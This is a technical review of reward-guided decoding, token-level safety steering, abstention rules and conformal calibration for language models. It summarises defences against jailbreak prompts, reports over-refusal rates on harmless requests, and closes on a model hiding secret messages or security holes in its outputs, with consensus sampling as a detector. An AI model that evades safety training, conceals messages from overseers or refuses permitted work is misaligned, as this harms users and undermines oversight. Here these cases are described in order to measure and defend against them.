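| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

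The chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, benefited least from the method because its shorter replies allowed fewer rounds of rejection. Part of the speed advantage may also come from the software, since the team wrote an efficient program for its own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function.

The methods save different things. For a 256-token reply, and with settings chosen for illustration, the work would be:

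| Method | Tokens generated | Scores calculated | User can see the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, 200 tokens considered per step | 256 | 51,200, by a small classifier | after 1 token |
| Blockwise, 4 blocks of 16 tokens | 1,024 | 64 | after 16 tokens |
| Speculative rejection, 16 candidates halved every 64 tokens | 1,920 | 30 | at the end |
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 16 | at the end |

### How well a beginning predicts the end

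All these methods depend on partial scores predicting the final ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured this on 50 prompts with an ordinary reward model. The correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third, and Kendall's τ rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, these values of τ mean that partial scores rank two replies in the same order as the final scores 71% of the time after one block and 92% after three. The earliest choices are therefore the least reliable, even though they influence everything that follows.

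Some of the error in scoring a partial response comes from where the text breaks off. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a reward model can give the better of two partial responses a lower score just because it ends mid-word. Most reward models are trained on complete responses, so *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains one on truncated responses as well and discards truncated examples that fail a score-consistency test.

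Small errors can also add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where the finished text must not contain c. An ideal system would write a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the system writes a 52.4% of the time. After 400 tokens, about 37% of the probability has shifted to different texts compared with an ideal system, and after 10,000 tokens about 98% has. The system still never writes c, so in this case the error changes how often each text appears but doesn't break the rule.

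In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the score lags one token behind. Every possible next token then gets the same score, so the score can't guide the current choice, although it can show that the previous token was bad. They therefore let the system delete tokens it has already generated.

### Dead ends

Steering works only if some available token leads to a good ending. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao et al., 2023) formally describes prefixes after which no such token exists. It calls a prefix a β-dead-end if the text that follows will end up toxic with probability at least β. This probability covers the randomness of sampling and uncertainty about what counts as toxic.

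Their rule limits how often the model may choose a risky token. If a token leads to a dead end, or directly to a toxic ending, with probability at least q, then

P(token | prefix) ≤ 1 − β × q

Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix, so in ordinary text generation q is either 0 or 1. With β = 0.9, the model may choose a token that creates a dead end at most 10% of the time.

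The team proved that the system can follow the rule without a list of dead ends, which nobody has. The system trains a small network with a reward of −1 for a toxic ending and 0 for any other ending. For each token, the network outputs Q, which is the negative of the probability of a toxic ending, and the token's probability is capped at 1 + Q. In the complaint example, which uses impoliteness instead of toxicity, "ridiculous" has a risk of 0.9 and therefore a cap of 0.1. The model gave it a probability of 0.5, so the excess 0.4 goes to "noted" and "important", whose caps of 0.8 and 0.9 are high enough to allow the increase.

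The main theorem uses the risk of the best possible continuation, but the team's network learned the risk of typical continuations, which can make the cap stricter than necessary. The method also removes tokens whose cap falls below a threshold, ε.

The team tested the method by having GPT-2 write 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and counting the prompts for which an automated tool rated at least one continuation as toxic.

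| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Banning a list of words | 76.8% | 27.0% |
| Drawing up to four continuations and filtering | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Dead-end cap, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Dead-end cap, ε = 0.4, plus filtering | 4.6% | 0.6% |

The cap did clearly better than filtering complete continuations on toxic prompts, and slightly worse on the others. Combining the two worked best, probably because they catch different errors. The same network, trained on text from GPT-2 XL, also worked on GPT-3. On a set of especially difficult prompts, the cap with ε = 0.3 reduced the share of toxic continuations from 53.8% to 4.9%. This stricter cap also made GPT-2 XL worse at predicting ordinary prose, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 21.6.

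Choosing the least bad token cannot rescue a prefix that is already a dead end. The risk of a prefix is an average over the possible next tokens:

risk(prefix) = sum of P(token | prefix) × risk(prefix + token)

Changing the probabilities of the next tokens cannot bring the average risk below that of the least risky token. If the possible tokens have risks of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, the best choice still leaves a risk of 0.90. If those figures already assume the best possible choices afterwards, later steering cannot lower the risk either. The system has to avoid the earlier token that leads to this position, because once there it can only delete text or stop.

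In one of the team's examples, the cap worked less well the later it was applied. The prompt describes a taxi driver who drives away yelling, and GPT-2 XL continued with a death threat that had a toxicity score of 96.2%. When the cap applied from the first token, the score was 2.6%. When it applied only after the model had written "I'm going to", the score was 5.4%, and after "I'm going to kill" it was 44.1%. In the last case, the best continuation the system could find was "something".

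### Ranking tokens by harmfulness

Later work applied token-level scoring to chat models and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In *Root Defense Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model's internal activity reveals harm as it writes. They trained a simple classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and applied it to the individual tokens of responses from five open models.

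The classifier could not reliably separate harmful tokens from harmless ones. It classified some tokens from refusals as harmful and some from compliant answers as harmless. Some responses began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so a single early judgement could not establish that the whole response was safe. The scores were still informative, because for harmful requests, refusals tended to score as more harmful than compliant answers. This suggests that the classifier detects whether the model is treating the request as harmful more than whether a particular token is harmful.

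The team's defence therefore ranks tokens instead of accepting or rejecting them. At each step it takes the model's likeliest tokens, estimates the internal activity that each would produce, and uses the classifier's scores to choose the next one. The results, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and two of harmless ones, were:

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before → after | Refused harmless requests, before → after |
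|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% → 5.3% | 2.0% → 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.0% → 1.3% | 10.0% → 6.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.0% → 0% | 32.5% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.0% → 0% | 6.0% → 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% → 0% | 6.0% → 6.0% |

An earlier defence, SafeDecoding, raises the probability of typical refusal phrases. It reduced Vicuna 13B's compliance almost as much, to 2.0%, but made the model refuse 38% of harmless requests. Ranking avoided this problem, though Llama 2 remained as overcautious as before. The defended models also generated text faster than the undefended ones, because the team added a small network that predicts internal activity. Without this network, Vicuna 7B's speed fell from 73 to 21 tokens per second, about half the undefended model's speed.

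When asked about the best way to steal a car, one defended model began "The best way of stealing a car is" and continued with "not advisable". A system that judged only the harmful-looking opening would have stopped a response that ended as a refusal. The defence fails when none of the most likely tokens leads to a safe answer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it also still refuses a harmless request if all of those tokens begin a refusal.

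### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

Three papers from 2026 try to get more information from an unfinished response. *TrajGuard* follows the model's internal activity over a series of tokens, while *ForeSight* tries to predict from the activity after the first token whether the finished response will be harmful. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* checks the response at a random 20% of steps. It found this much more effective than one check at the end, but the method stops the response instead of steering it.

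The closest successor to Controlled Decoding is *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026). They object that earlier methods change many responses that would have been safe anyway. For each possible next token, their method estimates the probability V that the finished response will be safe. It removes every token for which V is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the complaint example, a threshold of 0.5 removes "ridiculous" and gives "noted" a probability of 0.6 and "important" 0.4.

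The threshold also limits unnecessary interventions. Suppose that c is 0.1 and that the unmodified model answers safely 90 times out of 100. If the predictions are correct, fewer than one in ten of the responses that fall below the threshold would have ended safely. There is then at most one safe response for every nine unsafe ones among them. Since only ten responses are unsafe, the filter affects at most 1.1 of the 90 safe ones, or 1.2%. In general, if the model answers safely with probability p, the limit is

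c/(1−c) × (1−p)/p

With a threshold of 0.5, it rises to 11%. Real predictions contain errors, so the team sets the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses.

In one test on three sets of prompts, the filter increased the share of harmless responses more than Controlled Decoding did:

| Prompts | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
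| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The filter achieved these gains with settings that allowed it to alter 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, respectively. Controlled Decoding, by contrast, ran at the weakest of the five strengths that the team tried elsewhere. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, also labelled the training data and judged the results, so the filter and the judge may make the same mistakes. Over a wider range of settings, the filter kept responses closer to the original model's than the other methods did at similar levels of safety, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable or better.

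The proofs assume that at least one token always passes the filter. With perfect predictions, this holds whenever the prompt's value is above the threshold, because a prefix's value is an average over next tokens, and at least one token must match or exceed that average. In practice, the software draws only K candidates per step and can miss every token that would pass. If only one token would pass and it has a probability of 1%, 20 draws miss it 82% of the time. When all K candidates fail, the system picks the one with the highest predicted safety and continues, even if no possible next token would have passed.

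## Declining to answer when no candidate passes, since 2022

Like the value filter, a best-of-n system returns the highest-scoring candidate even when every candidate is poor. To abstain, it needs to judge each reply against a standard that doesn't depend on the other candidates.

### Scores without a zero point

The obvious standard is a minimum score, but most reward models learn only from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. The usual formula for annotators' choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

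P(a preferred to b) = 1 / [1 + exp(r_b − r_a)]

where r_a and r_b are the two scores. Only the difference matters. If two replies score 3 and 1, annotators should pick the first 88% of the time, and the same goes for scores of −3 and −5. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 10 for another would fit the comparisons equally well. The data therefore show which reply is better, but not which score separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

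In practice, a single network scores the replies to all prompts, so a score of 2 may mean roughly the same thing for different questions. A fixed cutoff can then work, but developers have to test whether it does.

### GopherCite's "I don't know"

GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind, had such a cutoff. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it from a language model with 280 billion parameters. It gives a short answer and backs it up with a quotation from a web page. The procedure has five steps:

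1. The software sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and retrieves up to ten pages.
2. The model writes more candidates than there are pages, up to 64, and sees one page at a time.
3. While the model writes a quotation, the software can block every token that does not continue a passage from the page, which keeps the quotation word for word.
4. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each answer together with its quotation.
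5. The system returns the top candidate, or "I don't know" if even that one scores below a fixed cutoff.

The team trained the reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, and also trained it to predict whether raters would find a single answer both plausible and supported. "Plausible" meant a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" meant, as with Sparrow, that the quotation convinced the rater. One answer gave the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem, but the quoted lyrics contained no date, so raters marked it plausible but unsupported. Another answer said that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. It was supported by its quotation but not plausible, because it didn't explain why the seeds are there. This label applies to one answer at a time, so it gave the reward model some of the information that comparisons lack, which may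 help explain why one cutoff worked for all questions.

The team tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and on 121 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The figures show the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

| Questions | First answer | Best candidate | Best candidate, declining about 30% |
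|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50% | 80% (of 64) | 90% |
| ELI5 | 46% | 67% (of 16) | 80% |

On Natural Questions, human-written reference answers reached 83.5%. GopherCite did better when it could decline, although the human writers had to answer every question. The team also tried scoring answers by the language model's own probability for them, but the reward model was better at identifying which answers to withhold.

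### Trading coverage for quality

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Raising the score cutoff lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring answers tend to be better, raises the average quality of the answers that remain. Declining questions at random would leave average quality unchanged.

The percentages do not show how many good answers GopherCite withholds. For every 100 factual questions, it gave 80 good answers when it answered them all and about 63 when it answered only 70. Declining the other 30 therefore avoided 13 bad answers but lost 17 good ones. By the same calculation, declining 30 of every 100 ELI5 questions avoided 19 bad answers and lost 11 good ones.

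Declining is worthwhile only if a bad answer does enough harm. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −c, the same values Stroebl and colleagues used for computer programs. Declining is then better than answering if c is above 1.3 for the 30 factual questions and above 0.6 for the 30 ELI5 questions. It would be better to answer everything in a pub quiz, while the cutoff should probably be higher still for questions about drug doses. A model can also make this comparison partway through a response. Under the rule in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), it abstains as soon as the expected reward of finishing drops below the reward for abstaining.

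These estimates are rough because the tests were small. With about 80 answered questions, the 90% figure has a margin of error of five or six points. The team also selected questions likely to have an answer. The Natural Questions set included only questions with known answers, and the ELI5 set only those whose top Reddit reply contained a link. Ordinary users ask vaguer questions, and a system might have to decline more of them to reach the same quality.

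### Supported answers can be false

On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Other raters compared the same answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones and judged only 22.2% both true and informative. The original language model, without search or quotations, scored 21.2%.

GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, which happens in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring answers to be supported by quotes encourages such mistakes. Few web pages state that an energy drink does not make people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains,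 because it found an article debunking the myth.

A higher cutoff on the same score would not reliably remove these errors, because the reward model was trained to reward answers that the quoted passage supports. It also receives only the passage and title from the page, so it can miss context showing that the passage is a joke or fiction.

On TruthfulQA, 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were true, whether or not they were informative, compared with 31.0% of the original model's. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as true but uninformative, so a system that always abstained would score 100% for truth and zero for information. The team ran this test without the cutoff, which may partly explain GopherCite's lower score.

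### Letting annotators reject every reply

A more direct remedy is to change what annotators can choose. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an option to reject all the replies. Economists use the same idea to model shoppers who can leave a shop without buying anything, and call it the outside option. Rho and Lee fix its score at zero. The probability that an annotator picks reply i from J replies is then

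P(i) = exp(R_i) / [1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J)]

where R_i is the reply's score. The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), for the outside option, so the annotator rejects everything with probability 1 divided by the same denominator. A reply with a positive score is more likely to be chosen than the outside option, and one with a negative score is less likely.

Two pairs of replies that look the same to an ordinary reward model now look different:

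| Scores | Picks the first | Picks the second | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| −1 and −3 | 26% | 4% | 70% |

In both rows, when annotators pick a reply, they choose the first 88% of the time. Only the rejections show that neither reply in the second pair is good enough. The standard for a good enough reply can vary with the prompt, since annotators may tolerate small errors in a poem but not in an answer about a date.

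Developers have to keep the rejections in their natural proportion. If they discarded half of them to balance the data, every score would rise by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and replies that annotators would narrowly reject would get positive scores. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let annotators mark both replies as invalid but excluded those cases from training.

### Small batches with an early exit

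With a meaningful zero point, a system can stop as soon as it finds an acceptable reply. Rho and Lee split a budget of 32 candidates into batches:

1. Draw a batch, such as 16 replies, and score them.
2. Take the best reply so far and compare it with a cutoff.
3. If it passes, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise draw another batch and compare the best of all the replies with a new cutoff.
5. If none has passed when the budget runs out, abstain or return the best reply anyway.

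In the cautious version, the cutoff rises with the number of candidates, because more candidates give the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. To set it, Rho and Lee collected scores from prompts for which the model almost never wrote an acceptable reply. If F(r) is the share of those scores at or below r, the cutoff τ for n candidates satisfies

F(τ)^n = F(0)

With the higher cutoff, the best of n replies to a hard prompt is as likely to fail as a single reply is with a cutoff of zero. In the experiment, the cutoff was 0.26 for four candidates, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

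Rho and Lee defined a false acceptance as an unacceptable reply that the scorer rated acceptable. Their table covers 2,000 decisions for each method:

| Method | Good, passed | Bad, passed | Good, failed | Bad, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, cutoff of zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches of 16, rising cutoff | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |

The stricter cutoff reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also withheld 474 more good replies, about three for every false acceptance it prevented. Even a cutoff of zero helps, since plain best-of-32 without any cutoff would have returned all 387 bad replies in the table's first row. Using batches with a fixed cutoff of zero reduced the average time per prompt by 22% but led to slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32.

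The test was narrow, using a model with 270 million parameters to continue film reviews. A continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it more positive than negative. The annotators were simulated, with the same kind of random noise that the formula assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how consistently people would reject replies to medical questions or customer complaints.

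### More samples, fewer abstentions

Even a fairly accurate scorer can fail on the hardest prompts. Suppose that it passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, and that the system returns one of the passing candidates at random. If a share p of the model's replies is good, the share that passes is s = 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a good reply from n independent candidates is

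(0.9p / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The first factor is the share of passing replies that are good, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes.

| Good replies | Candidates | Returns a good reply | Returns a bad reply | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 64 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 16 | 10% | 52% | 38% |
| 1% | 64 | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| None | 16 | – | 56% | 44% |
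| None | 64 | – | 96% | 4% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate that 67% of the replies that pass are good when 10% of all replies are good, but only 15% are when 1% of all replies are good.

As with imperfect program tests, drawing more candidates makes a pass more likely, and abstention less likely, but does not make a pass more reliable. On the 1% prompt, going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the rate of good replies by 5 percentage points and the rate of bad replies by 31. When the model cannot answer at all, which is when abstention is most useful, a system with 64 candidates abstains only 4% of the time.

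The cutoff has to become stricter as n grows, as in Rho and Lee's method. If the scorer passes 5% of bad replies with 16 candidates, it could pass only 1.3% with 64 for the system to abstain on impossible prompts equally often. The stricter cutoff would probably reject more good replies too. Returning the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one can help if the highest scores are reliable, but it brings back the risk of overoptimisation.

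Combining scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, majority voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones.

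A filter can also lower the success rate when there is only one candidate. An agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs with a single attempt at each. When a scorer had to approve the fix first, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Iyengar counted an abstention as a failure, however, and a company that would have to repair the damage from a bad fix might still prefer the filter.

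### Asking the model to abstain

It seems simpler to tell the model that it may decline. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a test on mathematical conjectures, the model must give a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "UNRESOLVED", and is told that a flawed proof is far worse than an honest admission. Without such instructions, models have an incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a test marks answers only as right or wrong, abstaining never gives the best expected score.

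Models often abstain more when asked, but not necessarily on the right questions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o mini abstained on none of 100 questions without an instruction to abstain, and on all of them with one. An external check that blocked answers led to abstention on 98%. Abstaining was the correct response to every question in this test, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have had a perfect score. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) similarly removes the right option from multiple-choice questions and deducts points for wrong answers, so answering can only lower a model's score.

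Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models abstain at the right times. The prompt stated a threshold t and told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below t. An abstention scored t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering gave a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above t. Moon ran 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions.

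The abstention rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the threshold. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. With this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

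Moon compared this with a threshold applied outside the model. The software obtained an answer to every question, then asked the model whether its answer was correct. It used questions with known answers to convert the model's probability of "yes" into an estimated chance that the answer was right, and showed the answer only if this estimate exceeded t.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | Accuracy | External threshold: answered | Accuracy |
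|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 0.5, the external threshold scored higher for all 12 models because the models answered far more questions with it and were still right well over half the time. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be clear, and at 0.9, both methods were about as good as never answering.

The external threshold had an advantage in this comparison because its estimates came from the same set of test questions. When Moon instead set it using TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, which also covers obscure subjects, it let through too many wrong answers. At t = 0.75, it scored worse than both the "I abstain" line and never answering. A threshold that works on one kind of question can therefore fail on another. Later methods with proven error bounds also depend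 on assumptions about how similar the questions are.

Training a model to follow thresholds gave mixed results. One trained model abstained on 99% of questions at t = 0.75, but answered more than 93% of them when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Training worked better on a different model. All the models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters. In an earlier test, four leading commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

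Another option is to train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with using reinforcement learning to teach the model itself to abstain. They used Qwen3-14B and trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Filtering by the model's calibrated confidence gave 20.2% coverage and a 23.0% error rate. Per 100 questions, the selector therefore gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, with four or five wrong answers under either method. On Natural Questions, which the selector had not been trained on, it beat the confidence filter but still scored worse than always abstaining.

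Together, these results favour using a cutoff outside the model to decide whether to answer when developers have labelled examples of the questions users will ask. The main advantage is control, because developers can raise or lower the cutoff and predict whether coverage will rise or fall.

### What to do after abstaining

The simplest fallback is to draw more samples, but the prompts that reach this stage are harder than average, as Stroebl and colleagues found with programs. Suppose that half of all prompts produce good replies 10% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If the scorer accepts 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, as in the earlier example, 46% of the replies returned after a first batch of 16 are good. About four fifths of the prompts that fail are of the harder type, so only 29% of the replies returned after a second batch are good. More sampling makes sense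 when the scorer rarely accepts bad replies. Iyengar found that, on programming problems with reliable tests, stopping at the first passing program for each problem and using the saved samples on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

Switching to another model helps less if the two have similar weaknesses, so a clearly stronger model is a better choice than one that is only different. In a set of 128 mathematics problems, there were 38 that both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B solved less than 5% of the time. Splitting the samples between the two models raised the success rate by 1.6 points, whereas the gain would have been five points if their failures had been independent.

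A clarifying question is more useful than a refusal when the request leaves out necessary information. If someone asks "When does the library open?" without naming a town, 64 candidates may describe 64 different libraries, and more sampling will not identify the right one. A low score alone does not distinguish an ambiguous question from a clear but difficult one, so the system needs another signal, such as candidates that are each well supported but contradict one another.

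Rho and Lee suggest handing the conversation to a human agent when none of a customer service chatbot's candidate replies passes the cutoff. The number of handovers depends on the cutoff, and many will involve replies that were acceptable. In their experiment, 548 of the 884 replies that the cautious version withheld were acceptable. An agent who can see the withheld draft could often check and send it instead of writing a new one.

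## Abstention rules with proven error bounds, since 2023

GopherCite's developers chose a cutoff and then measured how good the remaining answers were. In conformal calibration, the developer instead chooses an acceptable error rate and uses a set of questions with known answers to determine the cutoff. The bound on the error rate is proven for any model and any scorer, provided that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

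### How conformal calibration sets a cutoff

The proof relies on counting. Suppose a developer has 99 held-out questions and computes a misfit score for each right answer, such as one minus the probability that the model assigns to it. For a new question from the same source, the right answer's misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. If the software lists every possible answer whose misfit score is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99, the list will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although its lists will be long.

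Abstention needs a slightly different rule. The system answers when its confidence is at least λ and abstains otherwise. Let E(λ) be the number of the n calibration questions that it would answer wrongly with that cutoff. The developer takes the lowest λ for which

[E(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target error rate. The extra 1 treats the new question as an error in advance. With 99 questions and a target of 10%, the rule allows nine errors. With eight questions or fewer, no cutoff satisfies it, so the system always has to abstain.

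This works because of how the developer's cutoff compares with a second one, the lowest at which the system wrongly answers at most a share α of all n + 1 questions, including the new one. Each question is equally likely to be the new one, so at this second cutoff the chance of a wrong answer to the new question is at most α. The developer's cutoff is at least as high, because the developer counts the new question as answered wrongly when setting it. Raising a cutoff can only remove wrong answers, so the same bound holds at the developer's cutoff.

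### Calibrating when to stop sampling

Listing every acceptable answer is easy for a multiple-choice question but impossible for free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore calibrate a procedure that builds the list by sampling:

1. Draw a reply from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to a reply already on the list. Otherwise, add it.
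3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole list is high enough, or after 20 draws. Otherwise, draw again.

The procedure has three thresholds, for similarity, quality and confidence, and the counting argument above covers only one. The team used a method called Learn then Test, which treats each combination of thresholds as unsafe until the data show otherwise. It counts the calibration prompts for which the list contained no acceptable reply, and calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were ε, the highest rate the developer will accept:

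p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of failures)

With 100 prompts and an ε of 10%, four failures give a p of 2.4% and five give 5.8%. If the developer requires a p below 5%, a combination can have at most four failures. The simpler rule would allow nine, but it controls only the average failure rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With the stricter limit, the calibration prompts lead, at least 95% of the time, to thresholds that fail on no more than 10% of new prompts. Testing many combinations also requires a correction, since one of them might pass by luck. Among those that pass, the software chooses one that gives short lists and wastes few draws. If none passes, the method returns no thresholds.

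The guarantee is that the list contains at least one acceptable reply, but the user still has to find it. In the paper's main example, a model's first two reports on a chest X-ray mention problems that the image does not show, and only the third is acceptable. To help users find reliable content, the team calibrated another threshold that selects individual sentences and limits how often the selection contains any errors.

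Quach and colleagues tested the method on X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. The average failure rate over 100 trials never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced lists that were, on average, less than half as long as those from a rule that only counted replies. However, the guarantees depend on how the developer defines an acceptable reply. A summary was acceptable if it shared enough wording with one written by a person, so a summary with a wrong date could easily pass.

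### Abstaining when samples disagree

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that either gives a single answer or abstains, which suits users who want one answer rather than a list. Google's Gemini Pro first answered by greedy decoding, then wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 0.9. Gemini Pro also judged how many of the ten meant the same as the first, and that number was the confidence score. The team set the cutoff for this score with the (E + 1)/(n + 1) rule.

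One test used Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% error target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 8.2% of new questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. Using the answer's probability as the confidence score gave about the same error rate but raised abstentions to 21.9%. Many answers in this test were long, and the probability of a long answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores worked about equally well.

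Small calibration sets gave erratic results. With 15 questions, the rule allows no errors, and the system abstained on about half of new questions. With 20, the rule allows one error, and the system abstained on only 12%.

The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given. A system could still meet a 10% target if it abstained on 80% of questions and got half of the others wrong. In the Temporal Sequences test, 9.3% of the answers given were wrong, so the distinction made little difference. It matters more when a system abstains often, because users see only the answers.

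The guarantee also depends on the grader, Gemini Pro, which compared answers with the known solutions. The team checked 100 of its decisions by hand and calculated from them that the true error rate on Temporal Sequences could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

### When the questions or the settings change

All these proofs require that new questions be interchangeable with the calibration questions. For example, if 90% of the calibration questions are easy and 10% are hard, and the system wrongly answers 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, its overall error rate is 10%. If half of the users' questions are hard, the rate rises to 30%, even with the same model and cutoff. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so even with the original mix, someone who asked only hard questions would get a wrong answer 55% of the time.

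Quach and colleagues also exclude conversations, in which each prompt depends on the previous ones. If developers know how the mix of questions will change, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration questions of the kinds that will become common. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) lists several methods of this type. Developers usually don't know this in advance, so other researchers work on rules that keep adjusting during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares such methods on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

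The guarantee can fail when a model's settings change after calibration, even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated answer lists for eight small models on MMLU-Pro, aiming for lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time. They tested every model in a compressed version at a temperature of 0.5. Lists calibrated with the same settings contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Lists calibrated with a different temperature or degree of compression contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and only 50.8% in the worst combination.

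The "sofa" example shows how temperature can cause this. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 sets a minimum probability of 0.05, which keeps "sofa", "bed" and "floor" on the list. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "floor" drops from 0.087 to 0.016, so the same cutoff removes it. Other combinations of model and test lost little coverage or gained some, so developers cannot apply a standard correction. One remedy, which Doula and Mühlhäuser prove works, is to calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious cutoff. This protects only against settings the developer has tried, and it makes the lists longer.

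### Consensus sampling

Conformal calibration needs someone to mark answers right or wrong, which is impossible when nobody can recognise a bad one. For example, a model could insert a security hole into a long program or hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that inspecting the output cannot reliably reveal such things. Its method compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same response. A model that hides a message in a response will usually assign that response a much higher probability than the other models do.

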